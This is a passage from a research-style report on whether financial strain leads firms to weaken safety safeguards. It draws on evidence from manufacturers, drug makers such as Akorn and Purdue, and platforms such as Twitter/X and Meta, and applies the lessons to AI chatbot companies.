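Caskey and Ozel could not use a windfall to isolate the effect of financial pressure, but their results are some evidence against the explanation that busy firms both meet their forecasts and injure more people. If busyness were the reason, the firms that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries, but they had fewer than the firms that only just met theirs. The firms that only just met their forecasts had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts to spending that managers can postpone, as one would expect if they were straining to reach the forecast. Some firms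 presumably strained just as hard and still missed, which would raise the injury rate among the misses, so the true effect of the pressure may be larger than the measured gap.

Peter Madsen found something similar at 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, an accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results departed from its profitability goal, in either direction. The safest airlines were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that lower profits meant more accidents. But Rose used a model in which risk could move in only one direction as profits rose, so it could not have detected a peak in the middle.

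The analysts who set these targets may also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at firms followed by more analysts. Those firms also invested more in safety and were more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executives' pay contracts. Analysts' forecasts can tempt managers to cut corners in a particular quarter even if outside scrutiny makes the firm more careful in general.

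### When success is the danger

Some evidence points the other way. Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010), in *Why "good" firms do bad things*, found that large American manufacturers were more likely to break the law when they had exceeded their own aspirations or outsiders' expectations. The link with outsiders' expectations was stronger at prominent firms. The study covered 194 companies from 1990 to 1999 and defined illegal activity as convictions or settlements, including those for environmental violations, according to 3BL Media's *Quarterly Pressures Turn Good Execs Bad*.

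Mishina and colleagues offer two explanations. Managers who have had a great year fear doing worse the next, and they may also believe that they can get away with misconduct. The fear is close to target pressure, since managers are now expected to at least match last year's results. On that reading, the study contradicts the claim that poor results cause misconduct, but not the broader claim that pressure does.

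Pacific Standard's *Moral Dilemma of ‘What Have You Done For Me Lately?’* reports that prominent firms, meaning those on *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies, committed 382 of the 469 recorded offences. That share means little without knowing how many of the firms were prominent and how big they were. Famous companies also attract more attention from journalists and prosecutors, and the researchers relied partly on newspapers to find the offences. Mishina and colleagues found that, among firms that fell short of their aspirations, prominent firms behaved differently from the rest.

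Gao, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Too bad to fear, too good to dare*, found a more complicated pattern at listed Chinese manufacturers. As a firm's performance fell further below its aspirations, misconduct became more likely at first and then less likely. As performance rose further above them, misconduct became less likely at first and then more likely. If this holds elsewhere, a study that sorts companies only into "doing well" and "doing badly" could find more misconduct in either group, or no difference, depending on how far its companies were from their aspirations.

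A study of American metal mines suggests why both hardship and success can do harm. When the world price of a metal rises, a mine has more cash to spend on safety, but each hour spent on repairs or training also costs it more in lost output. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that price rises substantially increased both injuries and breaches of safety rules, while shocks that brought in cash without making output more valuable reduced injuries. Extra cash made the mines safer, but when prices rose, the incentive to keep producing outweighed that effect. For the same reason, Cohn and Wardlaw left the oil fields out of their oil-price test and counted injuries only at the owners' other workplaces.

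*Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, which links seven years of North American production data to recalls, associates running a plant above its full capacity with more than eight extra recalls. In the previous section's formula, a boom raises g, the gain from loosening a safeguard, while a shortage of cash lowers s, the chance of surviving long enough to pay for the harm. Either change can lead a company to loosen a safeguard, so a chatbot's users could face as much risk during a successful launch as during a bad quarter.

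### Applying this to AI companies

Leverage has the best record as a predictor in these studies, but it is a poor measure of financial pressure on AI companies because most of them are funded mainly by equity, which carries no interest and never falls due. By this measure, a start-up with two months' cash and no loans would look safer than a profitable carmaker with bonds. The findings on French exporters suggest that what matters is whether a company can cover its expenses. For a company that loses money, the nearest equivalent is runway, or how long its cash will last. But cash balances stopped predicting injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so there is less evidence for short runway as a predictor than for heavy debt.

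Profits are no easier to use as a measure of pressure, because many AI companies have never made one. A company that loses $10bn in a year when it planned to lose $12bn is not obviously under pressure. How far a company is from its plan is a better measure, but the studies disagree about what it predicts. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 20% below its internal plan in November 2026. A miss of that size is safer than a near miss if AI companies behave like Madsen's airlines, but it could be close to the peak, or beyond it, if they behave like the Chinese manufacturers.

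The kind of safeguard also matters. Several of these studies are about neglect. US investigators partly blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. An AI company that leaves posts empty on its abuse-review team is neglecting safety in a similar way. One that introduces sexual role-play is selling a new product, so the mines in a price boom are probably a better comparison than a factory that skips maintenance.

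Similar studies of AI companies would be unlikely to succeed. Most of the effects found in these studies are about 5% to 15%, and detecting them took thousands of records. Suppose AI companies loosened a safeguard in 20% of ordinary quarters and in 22% of quarters under pressure, a relative increase of 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 6,500 company-quarters of each kind, which ten companies would take 325 years to produce. Only a much larger effect could be detected in the record so far. A fall in the market for AI shares also tends to hit all the companies at once, which leaves few unaffected ones for comparison. The closest equivalent to the debt that fell due in 2008 might be a funding round that one company happened to have scheduled for the middle of a slump, after its rivals had closed theirs.

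Harm from chatbots is also harder to count than workplace injuries. Employers have to log a broken wrist, but there is no equivalent log for a teenager who has grown dependent on a chatbot or a patient whose mistaken belief it has encouraged. These harms surface mainly through complaints, lawsuits and press coverage, which disproportionately involve famous companies. And if a company lays off the people who read complaints, it may well record fewer of them.

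## What have drug makers done under financial strain?

Drug makers leave better records than most companies. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines before they are sold, inspects the factories, collects reports of patients who fell ill, and classifies recalls by how dangerous the fault was. Researchers have used those records to study how competition, executives' pay and stock-market pressure affect the safety of medicines. Very few have directly tested whether drug makers short of money make worse drugs.

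### Recalls, rivals and executives' pay

One direct test is a doctoral dissertation, *Correlations Between Management Behaviors and Financial Indicators with FDA Compliance* (Gutierrez-Perez, 2017), which reports an inverse relation between companies' financial indicators and their compliance with FDA rules. But only 21 of the 1,144 pharmaceutical engineers invited to take the survey finished it, far too few to support a conclusion either way. The study by Kini and colleagues used a much larger sample, but it covered many industries. Most of the evidence on drug makers concerns conditions that resemble financial pressure or often accompany it.

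Competition puts financial strain on drug makers by pushing prices down and leaving less profit on each pill. Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, found that more competition was associated with more recalls for manufacturing faults. They measured competition using the FDA's list of approved drugs and examined 939 recalls at 64 firms between 2002 and 2014, according to Roddel (2018), in *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry*. A generic drug must match the original it copies, but its maker has a lot of freedom in how to produce it. For example, FDA rules require a company to train its staff, but not to any particular standard. Shah suggested in Drug Discovery and Development that firms might respond to competition by hiring less experienced workers, servicing machines less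 often or buying cheaper ingredients.

Competition was associated with more recalls of drugs that could kill or injure, where companies have little choice, but fewer recalls over small faults such as minor labelling mistakes, where managers have more discretion. The researchers suggest that some companies under competitive pressure keep quiet about small faults. This seems more likely than competition making factories worse at avoiding dangerous faults but better at labelling. If so, a count of all recalls would understate the effect of competition. Counting AI companies' own announcements of chatbot failures could mislead even more, because most of those announcements are voluntary.

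How executives are paid may matter too. A stock option lets its holder buy shares later at a fixed price, so a chief executive with many options gains if the share price rises and loses nothing if it falls. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak studied 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the FDA from 2004 to 2011. Gilroy's *Throwing caution to the wind* (2015) reports that a recall was more likely in the year after a two-year period in which options made up more of the chief executive's pay. An article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) puts the increase at 35% when options rise from a quarter of pay to three-quarters, so a 10% chance of a recall would become 13.5%.

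The sample also included makers of food, drink, personal care products and medical devices, as Morgenson (2015) notes in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, so the result is not specific to medicines. Generous options also don't mean that a company is in trouble. The study is better evidence for the theory that people take more risks when someone else bears the losses. The effect was largely absent among founders, perhaps because they usually own many shares and so lose money when the price falls. Since founders still run many AI companies, options may have less influence there.

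Kim's 2023 working paper, *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health*, comes closest to testing pressure to meet financial targets. Kim classed a drug company as under short-term pressure if it ranked in the top quarter on any of several measures. One was how often it met or beat analysts' profit forecasts by two cents a share or less, similar to the narrow successes that Caskey and Ozel linked to workplace injuries. Another was how often it bought back its own shares when it would otherwise have narrowly missed a target.

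Kim tracked each company's version of a drug from the first report of a patient who fell ill after taking it until the company recalled it, if it did. Among companies making the same drug, those under pressure were 48% to 77.5% less likely to recall it on any given day, depending on the measure. Recalls were rare in both groups. Over a little more than five years, companies that often just met their forecasts recalled about 16 of every 10,000 drugs in the sample, compared with 28 at the other companies.

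Kim interprets the slower recalls as companies withholding bad news from the public, but a company may also recall fewer drugs because it makes fewer mistakes. In an example from Kim's paper, Bristol-Myers Squibb recalled some of its blood thinner Eliquis in 2017 after a customer found 2.5 mg tablets in a bottle labelled 5 mg. A company that never mixes up its bottles would have no such recall, and Kim's method would count it as slow.

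Kim also found 10% to 48% more reports of harm per drug at the companies under pressure. This is consistent with them delaying recalls, but it could also mean that more patients were taking their versions, since the analysis adjusts for company size but not the number of patients. The share prices are more informative. In the 60 days after a recall, shares in the slowest fifth of companies did about 13 percentage points worse than shares in the fastest fifth. If the slow companies were deliberately delaying recalls, their managers protected the next quarter's results in a way that harmed both shareholders and patients.

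### Thin margins on generic injections

Some makers of generic drugs are under constant financial pressure. Hospitals and pharmacies choose the cheapest version of a generic because they treat all versions as interchangeable and insurers often pay them the same amount whichever one they buy. Wosińska (2025), in *Testimony of Marta E. Wosińska, Ph.D*, told the US Senate that 16 of the 22 most commonly used generic injections sell for $1.50 or less. In *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483, Part 3*, former FDA commissioner Robert Califf writes that prices for older generics often fall below the full cost of making them safely, and that manufacturers facing losses will be tempted to skimp on quality or stop making the drug.

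Quality is a tempting place for drug makers to save money because buyers cannot see it. Woodcock and Wosińska made this central to their explanation in *How to prevent drug shortages yet sustain quality*, written when both worked at the FDA. A hospital pharmacist can compare two factories' prices but not their sterility, so a careful manufacturer cannot charge more for its care. Wosińska and Frank (2023) point out in *Federal policies to address persistent generic drug shortages* that hospitals also do not bear the full cost of harm to patients.

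Wosińska testified that companies under financial strain may employ fewer people in the quality department, give them less independence from production managers, and carry out fewer audits and investigations. Meanwhile the work gets harder, because a generic production line may switch among 20 to 30 products in a year, and a careless changeover can leave traces of one drug in the next. Releasing a doubtful batch is often a judgement call, and the company has a strong incentive to release it if the product has a low margin.

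The FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019) traces many shortages to this lack of reward for quality. FDA economists studied 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017. Of these, 47% were generic sterile injections, and 62% of the shortages followed manufacturing or quality problems, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Calls for Rating System to Mitigate Drug Shortages*. *Identifying market risk for substandard and falsified medicines*, based on qualitative research in China, Indonesia, Turkey and Romania, concluded that companies that cut costs to protect their profits raise the risk of substandard medicines.

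However, shortages are an imperfect measure of quality. Wosińska cites an industry report that 11% of drugs priced under $1 were in shortage, compared with 1% of those priced at $500 or more. Some of that gap must come from companies that stopped making unprofitable drugs. The FDA argues in a July 2025 white paper that investment in quality can pay for itself through fewer defects and less waste. If so, thin margins don't fully explain poor quality, though a company short of cash may be unable to wait for the savings. The agency is now testing a programme that scores how well factories manage quality (Twum, 2026, *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program*).

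The FDA's account describes a permanent condition, so it can explain why one manufacturer is less careful than another, but not why a manufacturer became less careful in a particular year. Explaining such a change requires a case with known dates.

### Akorn

Akorn, an Illinois company, made generic drugs, including injections and eye drops. In April 2017 the German company Fresenius Kabi agreed to buy it for about $4.3bn. A year later Fresenius pulled out, and Akorn sued to force the sale. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for Fresenius on 1 October 2018, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision in December. The ruling, *Akorn v. Fresenius Kabi*, covers both the company's earnings and its quality records.

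Akorn's quality failings came before its earnings collapsed. They concerned data integrity, meaning whether a company's test records are complete and protected from tampering. Without reliable records, neither the company nor the FDA can be sure that a batch passed its tests. By December 2016, a consultant hired by Akorn had reported serious failings at its plant in Decatur, Illinois. The consultant later testified that some of Akorn's failures would have been surprising even at a company that made Styrofoam cups. Yet 2016 was Akorn's record year, with revenue of about $1.1bn. Earnings collapsed only in the second quarter of 2017, when revenue fell 29% and operating income fell 84% from a year earlier. The court blamed new competitors and the loss of an important contract.

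Falling earnings therefore cannot have caused the original failings. Debt might have contributed, since Akorn had borrowed about $1bn in 2014 to buy two other drug companies. But the purchases also gave Akorn more factories and products to manage, so rapid growth is at least as good an explanation.

Akorn's conduct after its earnings fell is harder to interpret because the company was also waiting for Fresenius to take it over. In August 2017 its head of quality caused the company to send the FDA fabricated data about an antibiotic, azithromycin. During 2017 Akorn also replaced its regular internal audits with narrower checks on problems it already knew about. This could reflect a loosening of safeguards under financial pressure, but a company about to be sold also has reason to leave expensive repairs to the buyer. We cannot separate the two effects from the dates.

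Akorn went bankrupt in 2020, after which its lenders took it over, and it closed for good in February 2023. It dismissed all its American staff, including the people who investigated complaints and tested stored samples. That April, its bankruptcy trustee recalled the Akorn medicines still on sale, which numbered more than 70 and included products for people and animals. The recall notice stated that without a quality programme the company could no longer assure the drugs' identity, strength, quality and purity, but it did not state that the drugs were faulty.

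A lack of money ended a safeguard at Akorn, but not because the company chose to take more risk for the sake of revenue. The problem would be smaller for most chatbots, because a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers stops working when the developer shuts down, while Akorn's medicines stayed in pharmacies and homes after the company had closed.

### Purdue Pharma and McKinsey

Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, was missing sales targets rather than running out of cash. In August 2010 it replaced its original pill with one that was harder to crush and therefore harder to abuse, and sales then fell. In 2013 it hired the consultancy McKinsey, which recommended directing sales representatives towards the doctors who prescribed the most. Purdue adopted the plan under the name "Evolve to Excellence". According to the US Justice Department, some of the doctors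 it pursued were already writing 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as their peers.

The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* found that the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, withdrew about $11bn from the company between 2008 and 2016. The 2013 plan was thus a response to target pressure. It is unusually well documented because prosecutors obtained the internal presentations. A safety improvement had helped to create that pressure, and the same could happen to an AI company whose stricter chatbot drives away some of its heaviest users.

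Purdue's misconduct began before its sales fell. In 2007 an affiliated company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about OxyContin's risk of addiction between 1996 and 2001, when sales were growing quickly. Purdue itself pleaded guilty to three federal felonies in November 2020. It admitted that from 2007 to 2017 it had assured the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme to prevent the diversion of its drugs to illegal use, while it kept marketing to more than 100 doctors and other providers whom it had good reason to suspect of diversion. That period began three years before the new pill was introduced. The drop in sales can still explain the intensity of the 2013 campaign.

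The penalties came long after the revenue. McKinsey agreed to pay $573m to nearly all American states in 2021, and another $650m in 2024 to settle federal investigations. Purdue's 2020 agreement with the Justice Department set penalties of more than $8bn, but the company was already bankrupt and could pay only a small part. In November 2025, a court approved a $7.4bn settlement, funded mostly by the Sacklers. Shavell's theory would predict too little care from Purdue, since its assets were much smaller than the harm it was accused of causing.

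### Which of these records exist for AI?

Researchers could study drug makers because the law already required the data to be recorded. The table compares the main records with the nearest American equivalents for chatbots.

| Record for medicines | A use that researchers made of it | Nearest equivalent for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved drugs and their makers | Ball and colleagues measured competition | None, because chatbots need no federal approval before release |
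| Inspections with graded results | Koon reports a study of inspections and later shortages | Tests by outsiders whom the company agrees to admit |
| Reports of harm to patients | Kim timed companies' responses | Complaints, lawsuits and a few narrow reporting laws |
| Recalls classified by danger | Ball and colleagues separated serious faults from small ones | A company's own announcement that it has changed or withdrawn a feature |

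A drug company must pass on any report of a serious and unexpected reaction to the FDA within 15 days, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Schmidt reports in *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events* that about 10% of these reports arrive late, and that companies usually take longer to report deaths than other events. A report does not prove that the drug caused the illness, but a researcher can at least see when the company knew of a possible problem.

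California has a 15-day reporting deadline for AI too. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". The term covers events such as a death caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control, but not a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot. The European Union's AI Act is broader, requiring developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents that include serious harm to a person's health. It does not require those reports to be public, so they may be of little use to researchers.

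Inspections also affect how drug makers behave. Emily Cuddy and colleagues found that factories complied less the longer they went without an FDA inspection, according to RAPS's *FDA's lack of onsite inspections*. Iris Wang and Gopesh Anand found that factories with bad inspection results had fewer shortages afterwards, as Koon (2025) reports in *Study*. This contradicts a common belief that citations cause shortages, and suggests that factories fix the problems inspectors find. However, Wosińska notes that the FDA may bend its rules for a company that makes much of the supply of an essential drug. Still, if inspections restrain drug makers that are short of money, an AI company under the same strain but without such inspections may loosen its safeguards more readily than the pharmaceutical evidence implies.

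Chatbots should in some ways be easier to study than drugs. A drug maker rarely knows what happened to the patient who took its drug, whereas a chatbot company may have the whole conversation. It could count how often its product encouraged self-harm in the month before and the month after a filter changed, but no general rule requires it to publish the result. Outsiders can also test a chatbot from home, which costs much less than inspecting a sterile drug factory in India. But if a company relaxed a filter after a bad quarter and has since replaced the model, they usually can't go back and test the old version.

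## What did social media companies do when revenue fell or debt rose?

Social media companies resemble chatbot makers more closely than drug makers do. They decide what people may post and see, enforce those decisions with software and staff, and can change them overnight. Outsiders can sometimes measure the effect of a change, because many old posts stay online.

The main case is Twitter, which Elon Musk bought for $44bn in October 2022 and later renamed X. Within weeks the company had heavy debts, falling revenue, far fewer staff and looser rules. But Musk had promised looser rules before the company took on the debt, so it is hard to tell whether financial pressure led to the change.

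### Twitter's debts

Musk financed part of the purchase with $13bn of debt that Twitter had to repay. In 2021, the company's interest bill had been about $50m and its operations had generated about $630m of cash. Firstpost put the new interest bill at about $1bn a year. Interest rates then rose, and by November 2022 the bill for the next twelve months was close to $1.2bn, according to Cyprus Mail (2022). The credit agency S&P rated the debt B-minus, well within the "junk" range.

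Fortune (2023) reported that by January 2023 Twitter had only about $1bn in available funds, and that bankers were discussing how to replace $3bn of its debt at 11.75% interest. Interest on that portion alone came to about $350m a year. According to The Week's *Twitter*, Musk later told the BBC that the company had a negative cash flow of $3bn when he took over, which gave it "four months to live". The figures are consistent, since $1bn would last four months at a net outflow of $3bn a year.

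Twitter was under severe funding stress. However, Musk and his co-investors had put more than $30bn of their own money into the deal and stood to lose it if Twitter defaulted. They could afford to put in more, so Twitter would run out of money in four months only if they refused to help.

### Fewer staff and looser rules

Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's 7,400 employees within days of the takeover. X later gave figures on its safety staff to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which published them in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. Trust and safety staff worldwide had fallen by a third since the takeover. The company had cut its safety engineers by 80%, its public policy staff by almost 80% and the moderators it employed directly by more than half. The far larger group of contract moderators shrank by only about 12%.

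In November 2022 Musk also restored Donald Trump's account, stopped enforcing the rules on Covid misinformation and announced a "general amnesty" for suspended users. The amnesty reportedly brought back 62,000 accounts, 75 of which had more than a million followers, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety demands answers from Twitter about how it’s tackling online hate*. In December he disbanded the council of outside organisations that advised Twitter on safety. In April 2023 the company removed specific protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy.

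X told the Australian regulator that it had reinstated more than 6,100 Australian accounts, 194 of which it had earlier suspended for hateful conduct. It gave none of them extra scrutiny, according to B&T's *eSafety Commissioner Slams Twitter/X For Creating “Perfect Storm” For Online Hate*. Reinstating accounts and cutting staff can make each other's effects worse, because a company that readmits rule-breakers needs more moderators to watch them.

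Twitter, which was short of cash, also openly turned a safeguard into a source of revenue. Its blue tick had meant that the company had checked who was behind a prominent account. In November 2022 Musk began selling the tick for $8 a month without an identity check. Impersonators bought it at once, and one of them, posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly, announced that insulin was free. The harm was obvious, and Twitter suspended sales within days. It brought the product back in December with more checks, which partly restored the safeguard.

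### What happened to hate speech

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, measured the change in the first weeks. They drew up a list of 49 hateful words, using hate communities on the forum site Reddit, and collected tweets containing them from five random five-minute periods on each day of 2022. They then used software to discard tweets that were probably not abusive or were mainly pornographic. For comparison, they estimated how busy Twitter was by counting tweets containing the word "thing".

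Hateful tweets rose sharply after the takeover, while ordinary tweets stayed roughly level. The researchers also followed 195 people who had posted hateful tweets in October or November, and the hateful share of their posts quadrupled immediately after the takeover. Part of that jump may come from how the users were chosen. If most of the hateful tweets in those two months came after the takeover, then most of the tweets that qualified people for the sample did too. This selection problem doesn't affect the count for the whole year.

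A second study, *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), extended the record to June 2023 and excluded one common insult that often wasn't aimed at an identity group.

| Estimated weekly average | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +50% |
| Ordinary posts (three common words) | 17.0m | 18.4m | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |

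Hateful posts became about 38% more common relative to ordinary posts (1.49 ÷ 1.08). Of 100 posts that the filter picked out, the researchers judged 91 to be clearly harmful. Likes per hateful post rose by only 13%, so most of the extra likes came from the increase in hateful posts. The rise in likes makes Musk's claim that people were seeing less hate speech look doubtful, although likes are only a rough substitute for views.

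Posts with transphobic slurs rose most, by 260%. That figure is uncertain because the sampling periods covered under 2% of each week, and the sample included only about two such posts a week before the purchase and seven after it. The increase also coincided with an American boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender influencer, although the researchers left out the peak week.

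Neither study shows that Musk's policies caused the rise. In the longer study, hate speech began to rise shortly before the sale closed, when no rules had changed. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have been anticipating the lenient moderation Musk had promised, and note that an American election was also approaching. If users were responding to his promises, an owner's announcements can weaken a safeguard before the company changes it. Researchers can no longer extend the series in the same way because X cut off their access to its data during the project.

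### Debt or conviction?

In April 2022, before the debt existed, Musk told a TED audience that buying Twitter was "not a way to sort of make money" and that he did not care about the economics, according to Fortune (2022). He said he wanted a trusted and "broadly inclusive" public platform. He had also proposed looser moderation before the purchase, so the debt cannot explain why he originally intended it.

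Financial pressure can explain some of Musk's cuts at Twitter. The Australian regulator reported that the company's total workforce had fallen from 8,000 to 1,500, a cut of 81%. The number of safety engineers fell by 80%. If Musk had cut safety staff mainly because he disliked moderation, they should have been cut more deeply than other staff, and on these figures the engineers were not. The cuts look more like a desperate attempt to save money throughout the company.

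The changes to the rules are much harder to attribute to financial pressure. Advertising brought in about 90% of Twitter's revenue, and advertisers did not want their brands to appear beside abuse. An owner concerned only with making the next interest payment would have reassured them. Musk may have expected restored accounts to attract users, but he kept most of the changes after their cost had become clear.

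Advertisers left Twitter quickly. Its ten biggest spent $71m in September and October 2022 but only $7.6m over two months in early 2023, a drop of 89%, according to Sensor Tower estimates cited by Fortune (2023). In July 2023, Musk said advertising revenue was down by about half. In the second quarter of 2026 it was $367m, compared with $1.08bn in the same quarter of 2022, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* (2026). The $367m figure comes from the accounts of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX acquired X, formerly Twitter, when it bought Musk's AI company xAI, which had already absorbed X, according to Fortune (2026).

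Looser rules explain only part of that loss, because Musk's own posts also offended some brands and digital advertising was already weakening in 2022. But the looser rules probably caused some of Twitter's shortage of money, so anyone who looked only at the company in mid-2023 might easily have mistakenly concluded that the shortage led to the looser rules.

X made some concessions but did not go back to its old rules. It gave advertisers tools to keep their ads away from certain posts, announced that it would show hateful posts to fewer people instead of removing them, and hired an advertising executive, Linda Yaccarino, to run the company. In 2024 it sued the World Federation of Advertisers, accusing the federation's brand-safety alliance, GARM, of organising an illegal boycott. A judge dismissed the case in March 2026 and X appealed, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下X平台与广告商达成和解，结束长达数年的法律纠纷* (2026).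 The two sides settled in July, and the federation promised not to revive GARM, which it had closed in 2024.

Severe funding stress was probably the main reason for Twitter's staff cuts and sale of blue ticks, while the owner's opinions better explain the amnesty for suspended accounts and the weaker rules. Twitter took on the debt on the same day it changed owners, so a before-and-after comparison can't properly separate the two effects. A useful comparison would be a company that took on the same debt under an owner who favoured strict moderation.

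### Meta's limit on lost revenue

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has not been in danger of running out of money, but its internal documents describe in more detail than any from Twitter how a revenue goal can hold back a safeguard. Reuters reported on the documents in November and December 2025, in articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16bn, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It attributed about $7bn a year to the scam ads with the clearest signs of fraud. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for their ads, which discouraged some of them and earned Meta more from the rest.

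In the first half of 2025, Meta did not let the team that vetted suspicious advertisers take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135m of $90bn. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

If the team blocks suspicious advertisers in order, starting with those most likely to be fraudulent, each block uses up part of the $135m limit. Once it reaches the limit, the team has to stop, even if many likely fraudsters remain. The limit covered legitimate ads blocked by mistake as well as scams, so every mistake left less room for blocking real fraud. This gave the team a reason to act only when it was almost certain an advertiser was fraudulent.

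The $135m limit could have been severe or fairly mild, depending on how Meta counted the loss. The most obvious scam ads brought in about $3.5bn every six months, so if each blocked dollar counted as a lost dollar, the team could have removed less than 4% of them. But Meta sells its ads by auction, and when it blocks one, another advertiser usually takes the space. If the replacement paid 90 cents for every dollar the scammer would have paid, and Meta counted only the ten-cent difference, the team could have blocked $1.35bn of scam ads.

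Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but gave no corrected figure. He also said users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from prohibited ads to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027, so it was tightening enforcement, but slowly enough to protect its forecasts.

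Even if the figure is only a projection, a manager who treats it as a target will act much as if it were a rule. Executives can also easily use it to pass financial pressure down to a safety team. If they reduced the allowance from 0.15% to 0.10% after a bad quarter, the team would have to leave more suspicious advertisers alone, without any change to written policy. An AI company could do the same by telling its engineers that a new self-harm filter must not reduce daily users by more than half a percent.

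A company can have good financial reasons to keep a safeguard weak even when it isn't short of money. Meta expected fines of up to $1bn for scam ads, while the ads it considered legally riskiest earned $3.5bn every six months. It could have paid such a fine in full, and even if the fine had been certain, it would have cost Meta less than those ads brought in.

### Meta in bad years and good ones

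In 2022, Meta's annual revenue fell for the first time and its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value. The company was still making large profits, so it faced pressure to meet targets and weak investor sentiment, but not funding stress. It laid off 11,000 people that November and announced another 10,000 job cuts in March 2023.

Some of those cuts affected staff who dealt with fraud. According to the documents Reuters obtained, Meta laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It also restricted safety staff's use of computing power to free capacity for virtual reality and AI, and told them only to "keep the lights on". In 2023 safety staff estimated that Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of users' valid reports of scam messages. Stone replied that the company had since greatly increased the number of people working on scam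 ads.

This is some of the better evidence that financial pressure weakens safeguards, since the same management ran Meta before, during and after the slump. But Meta had underinvested in scam detection by 2022, and its heavy spending on new products left it short of computing power.

Meta's conduct in China is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its revenue from Chinese advertisers grew from $7.4bn in 2022 to $18.4bn in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of it came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Then, after what one document called a "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive), Meta asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%, and on 2024 revenue that seven-point rise is worth about $1.3bn a year.

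Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta was thriving at the time, whichever account is right.

Meta also loosened its moderation rules while its profit was rising. On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, lift some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, and stop using automated filters to look for less serious violations. Meta's profit for the quarter that had just ended was $20.8bn, up 49% on a year earlier.

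Zuckerberg called the recent American elections a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech. Critics saw Meta's looser moderation as an attempt to win over Donald Trump, who was about to return to office and had threatened Zuckerberg with prison. Neither explanation requires Meta to have been short of money. Zuckerberg had also long complained of excessive moderation, and Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes.

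Mark Zuckerberg admitted that Meta would now catch fewer harmful posts. The company later reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, along with a small rise in bullying and harassment on Facebook. So the change removed some needless restrictions and some useful ones. Advertisers mostly stayed, and revenue in the next quarter was 16% higher than a year before. Twitter's advertisers had cut their spending sharply after a similar change, but many of them could do without Twitter, whereas few wanted to give up Meta's audience.

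### When the money comes from people who want stricter rules

In early 2017 The Times of London reported that YouTube was showing well-known brands' ads beside extremist videos. Large advertisers, including the British government, AT&T and Johnson & Johnson, suspended their spending. Google, which owns YouTube, gave advertisers more control over where their ads appeared and barred new channels from earning ad revenue until they had 10,000 views. In June it also began putting warnings on some inflammatory religious and supremacist videos and stopped recommending them.

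Google's parent company increased its revenue by 22% in the quarter of the boycott, so Google was hardly in financial trouble. Still, the threat to its income led it to tighten its rules. Many of the changes affected which videos could earn money more than which could stay online, probably because advertisers cared mainly about what appeared next to their brands.

Banks went further with OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography. On 19 August 2021, OnlyFans announced that it would ban sexually explicit content from October, although most of its income came from such content and its profits were growing fast. It blamed its banks, and its chief executive named three that had refused or obstructed its business. Six days later, after an outcry from people who sold videos on the site, OnlyFans dropped the ban and said it had received the assurances it needed. The company's access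 to the banking system had changed, while what its customers wanted had stayed the same.

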